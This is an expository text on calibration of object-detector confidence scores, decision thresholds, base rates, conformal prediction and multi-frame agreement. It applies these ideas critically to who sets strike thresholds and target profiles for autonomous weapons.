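ECE covers only the boxes that a detector outputs. Suppose a set of pictures contains 1,000 trucks and the detector returns 100 boxes, each with a score of 0.95. If 95 of them are correct, the ECE is zero, yet the detector has missed 905 trucks. The missed trucks have no box and no score, so they do not fall into any bin. Küppers and colleagues therefore concluded that a detector's final output alone is not enough to calibrate scores against recall. The same limit applies to cameras that look for fire. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) notes that better-calibrated scores do not by themselves guarantee a given miss rate.

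An operator may also want to know how likely it is that an area is empty. According to *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025), ordinary detectors do not output that probability, so there is nothing to recalibrate. The study tested estimates derived from the scores of Faster R-CNN and another detector, CenterNet. For test regions of one fixed size, the ECE was 0.99, where 1 is the worst possible. A correction reduced this to 0.002, but the results were about as bad as before on regions of other sizes. If a detector draws no boxes, its scores give no reliable estimate of the chance that somebody is there.

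### Why training raises scores

Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss. The usual loss for one example is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the score of the correct class. The tank with a softmax score of 0.84 has a loss of 0.17. If training doubles the raw outputs for the tank from 6, 4 and 3 to 12, 8 and 6, the score rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02, even though the network had already labeled it correctly.

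Even when the network labels every training picture correctly, training can go on reducing the loss by making the raw outputs larger. The scores then also rise on new pictures, including those that the network labels wrongly. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes that rising scores improve calibration if the scores were too low to begin with. They produce overconfidence when the share of correct labels does not rise with them.

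Some detectors give scores that are too low. RetinaNet's training gives less weight to easy examples, which reduces the pressure towards extreme scores. Schwaiger, Henne and colleagues (2021), in *From Black-box to White-box*, tested it on people in COCO pictures and found its raw scores too low. Faster R-CNN's raw scores were reasonably well calibrated, but they became far too high after NMS removed duplicate boxes. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022), a preprint of the study by Huseljic and colleagues, reports a similar change from underconfidence to overconfidence.

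Removing duplicate boxes can make a detector overconfident, as an invented example shows. Suppose that ten boxes all score 0.9, nine of them around one person and one around a lamp post. Nine out of ten are correct, as the score implies. NMS then reduces the nine boxes to one, which leaves two boxes that still score 0.9, only one of them correct. Schwaiger and colleagues also tried correcting the scores before NMS, but both detectors were overconfident again after it. A developer therefore needs to check the final scores, after all the processing steps have run.

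### Temperature scaling and other corrections

Temperature scaling reverses the growth of the raw outputs. The developer divides all of them by the same number, the temperature *T*, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 2, the tank's raw outputs become 3, 2 and 1.5. The corresponding powers of *e* are 20.1, 7.4 and 4.5, which add up to 32.0, so the score for "tank" is 20.1 / 32.0, or 0.63.

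| Class | Score at *T* = 1 | Score at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Truck | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Bus | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the label does too. A temperature below 1 would raise the top score. The developer tries different temperatures on labelled pictures not used in training and keeps the one with the lowest loss. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* cites evidence that choosing the temperature with the lowest calibration error works better.

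Temperature scaling works less well for the sigmoid scores that many detectors use. A raw output of 0 gives a sigmoid score of 0.5, and 0 divided by any temperature is still 0. If only 30% of the detections scored 0.5 are correct, no temperature can fix that. Platt scaling can, because it multiplies the raw output by one number and then adds another, and the added number shifts the whole curve. Isotonic regression fits whatever rising curve best matches the test results, without assuming a fixed formula. The simplest method is histogram binning, which replaces each score with the share of detections in its bin that were correct, so every score in the top row of the reliability table would become 0.7.

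Kuzucu and colleagues compared several of these methods on D-DETR, using COCO and Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They measured the average gap, in points, between the score and the actual overlap.

| Correction | COCO | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| One temperature for everything | 12.5 | 20.9 |
| One temperature per class, low scores left out | 10.6 | 12.7 |
| Platt scaling | 9.6 | 9.6 |
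| Isotonic regression | 7.7 | 9.0 |

They then corrected 14 detectors of very different designs on COCO. Before correction, the errors ranged from 10.6 to 34.4 points. After isotonic regression they ranged from 6.7 to 8.9, and accuracy was almost unchanged.

Developers can also add a penalty for miscalibration during training, but Kuzucu and colleagues found this less effective than Platt scaling. The best detector trained with a penalty had a D-ECE of 8.7 points, compared with 0.9 for an ordinary D-DETR with Platt scaling. The penalty can even worsen calibration for tiny objects. In Zhang and Su's low-contrast drone pictures, it raised the calibration error from 6.9 to 7.6 points because it lowered the scores of boxes that were on a person but failed the IoU test.

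Any correction fitted after training needs labelled pictures like those the detector will process in use. Isotonic regression reduced D-DETR's D-ECE on COCO from 12.8 to 1.3 points when Kuzucu and colleagues fitted it on other COCO pictures. When they fitted it on a different collection of everyday photographs, D-ECE was 14.2 points, worse than with no correction. Calibration often fails in new conditions, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), although *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that YOLO detectors kept a low calibration error in bad weather.

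### Errors that depend on the size and position of the box

A correction based on the score alone gives all boxes with the same score the same corrected score. Küppers and colleagues tested whether that is good enough. They fitted corrections for three ready-made detectors on 70% of their COCO pictures, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

After an ordinary correction, SSD, a one-stage detector, had an overall error of only about 1.3 points. But when the detections were also sorted by width and height, the error was 10.7 points, hardly better than the 11.4 measured without any correction. Including box size in the correction reduced it to 4.7. These last three figures used the same bins, but the 1.3 is not directly comparable with them because finer bins change the measured error by themselves. Faster R-CNN had less of this problem. With detections sorted by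 size, the ordinary correction reduced its error from 18.3 to 5.2 points, and including box size in the correction reduced it further to 3.7.

For R-FCN, the third detector, the error also grew towards the borders of the picture. Schwaiger and colleagues saw the same tendency and suggest that it arises because the frame cuts off part of the object there. When a drone flies forwards, many objects first appear at the border. *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* (Küppers, Haselhoff and colleagues, 2022) gives an artificial example in which the scores are nearly right in the middle of the picture and increasingly wrong towards the edges. An ordinary correction shifts all the scores together, which improves them on average but makes those in the middle worse.

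Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* that size bias can also reduce accuracy. Expected average precision is highest when detections are ranked by their real chance of being correct. If small boxes scored 0.6 are right more often than large boxes scored 0.6, the combined list is in the wrong order. To test this, Gilg and colleagues divided CenterNet's detections in each class into three size groups and corrected each group separately. Their first attempt lowered the mAP from 40.1 to 35.7, because histogram binning gave every detection in a bin the same score and so lost their order. An improved version, with evenly filled bins and a continuous curve between them, raised the mAP from the original 40.1 to 40.4. The gain was small, so a size bias that seriously misleads someone reading the scores may have little effect on the mAP.

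The background also affects scores. Zhang and Su cut people out of infrared drone pictures and pasted them, with their pixels unchanged, onto different real backgrounds. Compared with pasting onto a similar background, the average score changed by 0.15 in one set of 44 tests and by 0.11 in the opposite direction in another set of 36.

### Calibration is not accuracy

Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 vehicles on a road are military, and a program draws a perfect box around every vehicle and labels each one "military, 0.9". The scores are perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the labels are correct. But they are useless for separating military vehicles from civilian ones, because any threshold would accept either all of the vehicles or none.

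A detector can also be badly calibrated but separate right from wrong detections perfectly, for example by giving every correct detection 0.6 and every wrong one 0.5. This ability to separate right from wrong answers is called refinement, and a probability needs both refinement and calibration to be useful. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) measures the two separately.

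Accuracy and calibration also vary independently in real detectors, though the cases are less extreme. *Beyond Classification* (2023) compared RetinaNet with FCOS, another one-stage detector, and found that they had the same average precision on medium-sized objects but FCOS was better calibrated. In *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an infrared person detector real temperature differences between each person and the surroundings. The detector was more accurate with these readings than with a greyscale substitute, but its ECE was 14 points, compared with about 5 when they shuffled the readings among the pictures. Temperature scaling did not close this gap.

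In a third example, Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on clear Cityscapes scenes and then tested D-DETR on foggy versions. The calibration error rose only from 9.0 to 10.0 points, but a combined measure of false, missed and badly placed boxes rose from 56.8 to 69.5, where 100 is the worst result. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes of this work that recalibration can correct confidence scores while accuracy still falls.

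### Uncertainty, belief and the single case

A score of 0.6 can have different causes. Küppers (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, distinguishes uncertainty due to random effects in the data from uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge. A blurred picture of a truck is an example of the first kind, and more training pictures may not help much. A sharp picture of a vehicle unlike anything in the training set is an example of the second. More training pictures would help here, but without them the network may give the vehicle 0.95, because its training never tied unfamiliarity to a low score. Huseljic and colleagues describe a flock of sheep crossing the road in front of a car whose detector can recognise only cars and pedestrians. Ideally, the system would detect that the situation is new and leave the decision to the driver.

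One way to estimate a lack of knowledge is to train several networks separately and see whether they agree. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) averages the scores over all the networks, including those that found nothing. If one network out of five finds an object and scores it 0.9, the combined score is 0.18. Running five networks takes about five times the computing of running one, which is hard to fit on a small drone, and networks trained on the same pictures may all have the same gaps in their training.

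Researchers often talk about confidence scores as if they were beliefs. In a 2022 chapter, Küppers and colleagues describe a classifier's score as "indicating its belief about the prediction's correctness". This is convenient shorthand, but a person's justified belief involves more. A soldier who believes that a vehicle is a tank can usually give reasons, such as its tracks and turret, and can change her mind if she hears on the radio that a farmer is moving an excavator along that road. An ordinary detector computes its score from the image alone, so the radio report does not affect it. A person can reasonably base a belief on a calibrated score, but she needs to know how the developer tested the detector and whether the test images resembled the current scene.

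Even a calibrated score describes a group of detections. Suppose a detector labels 1,000 vehicles "tank" with a score of 0.9, and 900 of the labels are correct. Of the 800 vehicles in the open, 780 are tanks (97.5%), but of the 200 half hidden under trees, only 120 are (60%). The detector is perfectly calibrated at 0.9, yet 60% is the better estimate for a half-hidden vehicle. Dividing the vehicles further, by type or time of day, could change the estimate again. Each division also leaves fewer test pictures in each group, and there are too few for a reliable estimate long before the group is narrowed to one particular vehicle.

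## How a threshold turns a score into a decision

The software acts only on detections that score above the confidence threshold, so whoever sets the threshold chooses which kind of mistake the system will make more often.

Suppose a tester shows a detector 1,000 vehicles, of which 500 are targets, and counts the results at four thresholds. The figures are invented.

| Threshold | Targets found | Other vehicles flagged | Recall | Precision |
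|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 490 | 75 | 98% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 475 | 30 | 95% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 450 | 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 350 | 2 | 70% | 99% |

Raising the threshold only removes detections, so it cannot find more targets or wrongly flag more of the other vehicles. It usually increases precision, but it can also lower it. In the earlier example of five "truck" boxes, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 removes a correct box scored 0.60 but keeps a wrong one scored 0.70, so precision falls from 75% to 67%.

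Each row of the table is an operating point, and which one is best depends on how bad each kind of error is. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 avoids wrongly flagging eight vehicles but misses 100 more targets. That is worthwhile only if wrongly flagging a vehicle is more than 12.5 times as bad as missing a target.

### Putting a price on each error

Decision theory generalises this comparison. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) gives the derivation for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a target, C_FP the cost of acting on a non-target (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of failing to act on a target (a false negative), with correct decisions having zero cost.

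1. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP.
2. If it does not act, it is wrong with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × C_FN.
3. Acting is better when (1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN.
4. Solving for *p* gives the rule: act only if *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a wrong strike is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 99 / (99 + 1), or 0.99. When the probability that an object is a target is 0.95, striking has an expected loss of 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 and holding back has an expected loss of 0.95, so the system should hold back even though the object is very probably a target. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about banks, which can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

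| How many times worse a wrong action is than a wrong omission | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 0.99 |
| 999 | 0.999 |

The table can also be read from right to left, to find how bad a threshold implies one error is relative to the other. The maker of the cat flap chose 0.80, which makes sense if letting a fox into the kitchen is four times as bad as leaving a cat out in the rain. A threshold of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally bad. According to *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), the common practice of accepting the class with the highest score is also optimal only when all errors are equally bad.

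The costs need not be money, as Elkan notes, but they must all be measured from the same baseline. His example is a well-known set of German loan data. Its published costs count the lost profit as a loss when the bank rejects a good customer, but leave out that profit when the bank accepts one. It is easy to make a similar mistake with a weapon. The cost of not striking is the difference between the result of striking now and whatever would happen otherwise. If another drone can look at the same vehicle in ten minutes, that difference may be small, even if the target is valuable.

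The rule also needs a probability, so it depends on calibrated scores. Gilg and colleagues consider uncalibrated scores largely useless for automated systems. But Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a single fixed threshold only requires scores to fall on the correct side of it. If the threshold is 0.99, objects scored above it must have a true probability above 0.99, and objects scored below it must have a lower one. Errors that don't move a score across the threshold don't affect the decision.

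A high cost ratio puts the threshold where scores are hardest to check. If 300 detections above a threshold all turn out to be correct, a tester can be 95% confident that at least 99% of such detections are correct. A single error raises the number needed to 473, and a standard of 99.9% takes about 3,000 detections without any error. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited text models that choose among written options and found that calibration failed at the top of the scale, where an extreme cost ratio places the threshold. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) reports a related problem in an older program that looked for vandalism in Wikipedia edits. If a false accusation is 30 times as bad as a missed vandal, the threshold should in theory be about 0.97. For any higher cost ratio, the threshold that worked best in practice was 1, at which the program no longer told vandalism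 from honest edits. For a weapon, the equivalent result would mean that no threshold is usable and that the detector is not good enough for the task.

### Who chooses the number

Treating a wrong strike as 99 times as bad as a missed target is a value judgement, and testing cannot show that the figure should be 99 rather than 10 or 10,000. Every threshold implies such a judgement, even if nobody wrote it down or an engineer simply left the default of 0.5 in place.

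Flores and colleagues want doctors to combine probabilities with value judgements openly, and to fit a program's sensitivity to what people want rather than to a fixed standard. In medicine, both kinds of error, needless treatment and missed disease, usually harm the patient, who can be asked about them. With a weapon, the two errors harm different people. A wrong strike kills whoever is in the vehicle, while a missed target harms the attacking force and those it protects, a group that nearly always includes the person who sets the threshold.

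It is often unclear who sets the threshold. The developer may choose it while tuning the detector, an officer may change it before a mission, or a ministry may fix it for a whole class of weapons. TechRadar reports that people set the parameters for the Swedish drone that chose its own target, but it doesn't give a threshold or name anyone responsible for one. Common research practice doesn't help. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from major machine-learning conferences and found that most evaluated their programs at a fixed threshold or on a fixed number of top-ranked results. It recommends testing across many thresholds and base rates instead.

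A single threshold also has to cover mistakes of very different severity. In Elkan's bank example, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment depends on its size, so the right threshold changes from one payment to the next. The harm from striking the wrong vehicle varies at least as much. If striking a bus with forty passengers is forty times as bad as striking a car with only a driver, and the right threshold for the car is 0.99, then the right threshold for the bus is 0.99975. A detector that has mistaken a bus for a military truck cannot make that adjustment, because its output does not identify the vehicle as a bus.

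Some people will object that no finite value can be put on a civilian's life. That would make C_FP infinite and the threshold 1, so the system would never act. Anyone who accepts a lower threshold accepts some trade-off between the two errors, although they may reasonably deny that the ratio expresses what a life is worth. The rule also applies to only one decision at a time, and errors add up over many decisions. If an army made 10,000 strikes, each with a probability of exactly 0.99 of being right, it could expect to hit about 100 wrong vehicles.

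The Neyman-Pearson approach sets a threshold without requiring the user to state how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The user sets a ceiling on the rate of one kind of error, then makes the other as rare as possible. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) applies this approach to sorting texts. A commander could, for instance, require that the detector flag no more than 2% of non-targets. The ceiling is still a value judgement, but many people find it easier to discuss than a ratio of harms. Its weakness is that 2% of non-targets can be a few vehicles or many, depending on how many non-targets are on the road.

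### The same detector on two roads

At a threshold of 0.7, the detector in the first table finds 90% of targets and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles in view are targets, it flags 450 of them and 10 of the others, so about 98% of its detections are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 are targets, it flags on average 18 of them and 19.6 of the other 980, so only about 48% of its detections are correct.

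| Targets among 1,000 vehicles | Correct detections | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| 20 | 18 | 19.6 | 48% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |

The rows differ only in the base rate, the share of vehicles that are targets. The detector's recall and false-alarm rate are the same, and the images are no harder. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, the precision is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). As targets become rarer, the false-alarm term *f*(1 − *b*) dominates the denominator and precision falls. A precision figure from a test range full of armoured vehicles therefore does not apply to a road behind the front, where most of the traffic is civilian.

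Base rates distort individual scores in the same way. Developers often train on roughly equal numbers of each class, or give the rare class extra weight, which has much the same effect. The resulting scores are then right for a world in which half of all vehicles are targets. Elkan proved how to correct them, and *Misaligned by Design* (2025) describes an equivalent formula published by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker in 2002. It is easiest to follow in odds:

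1. A score of 0.95 means odds of 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1.
2. In the balanced training set the odds before looking at the picture were 1 to 1, so the picture itself multiplied them by 19.
3. If 2% of vehicles are targets, the odds before looking are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.
4. Multiplying by 19 gives 19 to 49, which is a probability of 19 / 68, or about 0.28.

A vehicle that the detector labels "target, 0.95" is therefore probably not a target. For the real probability to reach 0.99 on this road, the evidence in the image would have to multiply the odds by 99 × 49, or 4,851, which corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 0.9998. The cost ratio and the base rate affect this product equally, so a cautious cost ratio gives little protection if the developer has ignored the base rate.

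The correction assumes, as Elkan states explicitly, that only the base rate changes. Targets and non-targets must each look the same as they did in training. Flores and colleagues think this is reasonable for many diseases, which tend to produce the same signs wherever they occur. The assumption is much less safe for vehicles, because a drone that leaves a battlefield for a town encounters not only fewer targets but also buses, ambulances and farm machinery that may have been rare in its training pictures. The false-alarm rate of 2% would then change along with the base rate.

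Somebody also has to know the new base rate, but nobody surveys traffic in enemy territory to measure it. If the share of targets could be anything from 1% to 10%, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a probability anywhere between 0.16 and 0.68. Flores and colleagues recommend calibrating over the whole range of plausible base rates. That helps keep the calculation sound but doesn't narrow the range.

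### Declining to decide

Besides acting or moving on, a system can abstain, which in practice means taking another look, requesting a different sensor or referring the case to a person. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for when to abstain in papers of 1957 and 1970. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for an abstention, where *c* is less than 0.5. Giving the most probable answer has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that it is correct, so abstaining is better whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*. If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer only when *p* is at least 0.9.

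When the two errors have unequal losses and the system can look again, there are two thresholds. Suppose the loss is 99 for a wrong strike, 1 for a missed target, and 0.1 for a second look, and let *p* be the probability that the object is a target. Striking is better than looking again only if (1 − *p*) × 99 is below 0.1, so *p* must be above 0.999. Dismissing the object is better than looking again only if *p* is below 0.1. Between these thresholds, the system should look again. The second look raises the threshold for striking from 0.99 to 0.999 because a strike now has to beat a better alternative than dismissing the object.

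Abstaining works only if the system can do something useful afterward. A drone with a working link can send the picture to its operator. One that has lost its link and is running out of battery may have no third option, and then abstaining is the same as not striking.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states that Chow's rule is optimal if the true probability of each class is known, but detectors only estimate these probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of satellite and aerial image classification, shows that when the estimates are inaccurate, the rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and abstentions, and a separate threshold for each class does better.

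A more serious gap concerns kinds of object that were absent from the detector's training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for an object that resembles two known classes, from novelty rejection, for one unlike anything in the training data. A threshold on the score handles ambiguity fairly well, because the scores of the two classes tend to be close. It may do nothing about novelty. A cat flap that abstained below 0.80 would still have let in the fox, which scored 0.85. The developer has to add a separate check on how unusual the picture is to catch such cases.

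### Guarantees and what they cover

Trying several thresholds on test pictures and keeping one that looks good gives no guarantee about new pictures. Conformal prediction, a family of methods, gives such a guarantee without requiring knowledge of how the network works. The program outputs a set of labels instead of a single label, and the set is guaranteed to contain the true label at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%.

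A simple version needs 99 labelled pictures that were not used in training. The developer takes the network's score for the true class in each picture and sorts these scores from highest to lowest. If the 90th score is 0.30, the program will output every label that scores at least 0.30 on a new picture. A vehicle that scores 0.55 for "tank", 0.35 for "truck" and 0.10 for "bus" gets the set "tank or truck". If the new picture comes from the same source as the 99, the score of its true class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, and in that case the set includes the true class.

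The condition about the source is called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new pictures together must make no difference. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) broke this condition by calibrating a tumour detector on tissue images from some hospitals and applying it to images from others, and the guarantee failed. It also failed when they kept the hospitals the same and changed only the proportion of images with tumours, which is the base-rate problem again. Recalibrating with 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals restored the guarantee. To do the same, a military developer would need labelled pictures from the area of the coming attack, taken in similar conditions.

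Even where the condition holds, the 90% is an average. In a test with seven skin conditions, Mehrtens and colleagues met their overall target, but coverage was above the target for common moles and below it for every other class, including melanoma. A vehicle detector's guarantee could similarly hold overall because cars are numerous and easy to classify, yet fail for ambulances. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives the same warning about subgroups.

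A guarantee that holds only on average is a particular problem for a system that acts only on clear answers. Suppose a program with two labels, "target" and "other", processes 1,000 vehicles. For 800 it outputs both labels, so the correct one is always included. For the other 200 it outputs one label, and 100 of those are wrong. The output includes the correct label for 900 of the 1,000 vehicles, which meets a 90% guarantee, but half of the single-label answers the system could act on are wrong. Mehrtens and colleagues therefore advise against using conformal prediction to pick out reliable answers.

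Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, are more hopeful about the two-label case. They treat any set other than a single label as an abstention and prove what the error rate of the single labels must be. If no set is empty, all the errors fall on single labels, so their error rate is the overall error rate divided by the share of single labels, here 10% / 20%, or 50%. A developer can at least calculate this in advance and tighten the overall guarantee until the result is acceptable, though the system will then abstain more often. But the calculation does not separate false "target" answers from false "other" answers, and it also holds only if the pictures are exchangeable.

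For object detectors, the guarantee can protect against missed objects rather than false detections. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) shows how to set a detector's confidence threshold so that a chosen error stays below a chosen level on average. The method requires an error that never grows as the detector keeps more boxes. This is true of the number of missed objects but not the number of false boxes, so the method protects against too few detections. In its simplest form it only counts boxes, so three boxes around haystacks would make up for three missed trucks. Protection against too few detections may suit a railway camera that must not overlook an obstacle, but it pushes the threshold down, which makes it of little use against false positives in a weapon. The method also assumes that the images are independent of each other,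 which hundreds of consecutive frames of one truck are not.

Learn then Test is among the methods that do address the accuracy of the accepted answers. It accepts a threshold only if the test results would be very unlikely with an accuracy below the target. Brom compared it with the ordinary method of choosing a threshold whose measured accuracy reaches the target. The ordinary method missed the target in 147 of 190 evaluations, and Learn then Test missed it in none. The ordinary method does badly because a threshold that just passes often does so by luck.

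All 190 evaluations drew their calibration and test items from the same source. When Brom calibrated one model in English and used it in 51 other language settings, it reached the promised 95% accuracy in only 8. Ordinary typing errors were enough to push accuracy below the promised level after calibration on clean text. On newly collected items, the methods with a safety margin, including Learn then Test, reached the promised level in four of six cases. These results come from text models and don't directly measure performance on camera images, but the mathematics is the same for images, and rain or a new region could have the same effect as the typing errors.

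### Agreement across frames

A camera delivers perhaps thirty images a second, so it seems natural to require several detections in a row before the system acts. *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) discards any object that appears in fewer than five consecutive frames as a probable false positive.

The benefit of requiring several detections in a row depends almost entirely on whether errors in neighbouring frames are independent. If a detector wrongly flags a type of vehicle in 5% of frames and the errors are independent, the chance of three errors in a row is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.01%. If the same view causes the same error every time, the chance is still 5%.

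| Chance that an error repeats in the next frame | False detection in all three frames |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 0.0125% |
| 50% | 1.25% |
| 90% | 4.05% |
| 100% | 5% |

On the road with 20 targets among 1,000 vehicles, requiring a detection in each of three frames would cut the 19.6 false detections to almost none if errors were independent between frames. The system would then find only about 15 of the targets, because each target has to pass the threshold three times. If the same errors repeated in every frame, the detector would still flag 18 targets and 19.6 other vehicles, and precision would stay at 48%.

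Real errors are much closer to the bottom of the table than designers usually assume. Three frames take about a tenth of a second, during which a drone moves a few metres and the picture barely changes, so the same error can recur in each frame. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, studied this in recordings from a car with a laser scanner. In one scene, the detector repeatedly reported a vehicle at the roadside, with a score of only about 0.15 each time, where there was only a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles. In a simplified calculation that treated the errors as independent, four such detections raised the probability of a real vehicle to 0.998.

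The same mistake can also make the probability too low for an object that is really there. Tracking software had followed a distant car for some time, with a probability of 0.999 that it existed, when the detector missed it for three frames, even though the car was still there. If the detector misses a car 5% of the time at random, three misses in a row lower that probability to 0.11. If misses tend to persist, it falls only to 0.875.

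Motro and Ghosh then changed the tracking software to also keep a record of suspected false objects. It treated an object as more likely to be false if it stood still or was no longer detected from another angle. This raised a standard tracking score, which has a maximum of 100, from 81.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with a weaker one. Movement would help less with parked vehicles, which are common among both military and civilian targets.

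Relying on earlier detections can also make a system accept too many false ones. *Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition*, a 2018 study of moving objects in video, lowered a car detector's threshold by 1% after every frame in which it had found a car. In one set of videos, recall rose from 12.9% to 20.5%, but precision fell from 100% to 56.3%. More elaborate ways of combining frames do better, but they still reduce errors far less than independent frames would. *TSdetector* (2024), a system that looks for polyps in videos of the bowel, shares image features between neighbouring frames. It reduced the false-positive rate from 17.2% to 10.2%. Requiring two independent frames to both be wrong would have reduced it to 3%, though the comparison is rough because the system does not count votes.

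Another way to seek independent classifications is to run several different networks on the same picture. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) tested committees of up to five networks, retrained to make their errors less alike, and they performed far worse than committees of independent networks would have. Different sensors with separate training data should share fewer faults. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that even then it is hard to estimate how strongly failures depend on each other, because good systems fail too rarely to provide the data.

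An image from a new angle is more useful than another from the same angle. *Confidence level estimation in multi-target classification problems* (Shin, Isaacs and colleagues, 2018) describes a method by which an uncrewed vehicle updates its confidence in a target's class with each sonar image and predicts how confident it would be after the next one. The vehicle can then plan a path to the positions where another image would be most informative. Shin and colleagues tested the method only on simulated sonar images. A different angle might reveal that a supposed vehicle is a signpost, but a detector that has no class for tractors and labels them "tank" may do so from every angle.

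## The pre-set action and who selects the target

Once a detection has passed the threshold, the system carries out an instruction that someone gave it earlier. If the system acts by itself, this instruction is a conditional rule. When the detector gives an object a listed label with a score above the threshold, and the object is inside the permitted area during the permitted time, the system acts. With *L* for the list of labels, *t* for the threshold, *A* for the area, *P* for the period and ∈ for "is in", the rule is:

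act if label ∈ *L* and score > *t* and position ∈ *A* and time ∈ *P*

Suppose the owner sets the cat flap to open between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. for anything on the doormat that scores above 0.80 as a "cat".

| Animal on the doormat | Label and score | Time | Latch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household's cat | Cat, 0.92 | 8 a.m. | Opens |
| Household's cat | Cat, 0.92 | 11 p.m. | Stays shut |
| Household's cat, wet | Cat, 0.60 | 8 a.m. | Stays shut |
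| Fox | Cat, 0.85 | 7 p.m. | Opens |
| Neighbour's cat | Cat, 0.95 | Noon | Opens |

The fox gets in because the detector makes a mistake, but the neighbour's cat gets in even when the detector works correctly, because the owner meant to admit only her own cat and set a rule that admits any cat. A flap that reads her cat's microchip would have stayed shut, since it checks for one individual rather than a class.

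A condition has no effect unless someone puts it into the rule. If the owner wants the flap to stay shut when her cat is carrying a live mouse, a developer has to add a class for mice, and the detector has to recognise a mouse in a cat's mouth at dusk. Similarly, a white flag on a truck does not change the action of a weapon whose rule covers only trucks.

### Target profiles

In a weapon, the target profile is the part of the rule that describes what to attack, and it can be much simpler than a class label. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), which summarises the ICRC's position, lists heat, movement, shape and speed as characteristics that a sensor may compare with a profile.

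With an object detector, the profile consists of the listed labels and the threshold. A commander may set it with a single word, such as "truck", but the detector's training determines what it counts as a truck. The commander therefore adopts a description that other people shaped and that nobody can read in full.

A label covers only how a thing looks, so the profile has to use visible features as stand-ins for militarily important facts, such as a cargo of ammunition. In the legal study *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) calls these features proxies and notes that a match is only as reliable as the link between the proxy and the legally relevant fact. He also warns about weapons that might adjust their own profiles or thresholds after launch. It would then be hard to tell whether a weapon was applying a description that people had approved or making a new one.

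### Mines, homing munitions and guidance

Several other arrangements look like a pre-set action to an observer, because in each a machine acts on its own shortly before an explosion. They differ in what people have decided beforehand.

| Arrangement | What people settle | What they leave to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | The particular object | The path to it |
| Recommendation software | The particular object, after seeing a suggestion | The suggestion |
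| Pressure mine | The place and the pressure needed | Only the reaction to pressure |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | The area and the types of signal | Which radar to attack |
| Pre-set action with a detector | The area, time, labels and threshold | Which object to attack |

Terminal guidance steers a weapon over the last part of its flight to an object that a person has picked. It becomes a pre-set action if the software is allowed to switch to another object. Suppose a pilot marks a truck, smoke hides it for two seconds, and the software then follows the nearest thing it labels "truck". If that is a different truck, no person has picked it. Sari describes a commercial example, the Israeli SPICE-250 bomb. A pilot assigns each bomb a target, but according to the manufacturer, the user's policy determines whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack something else.

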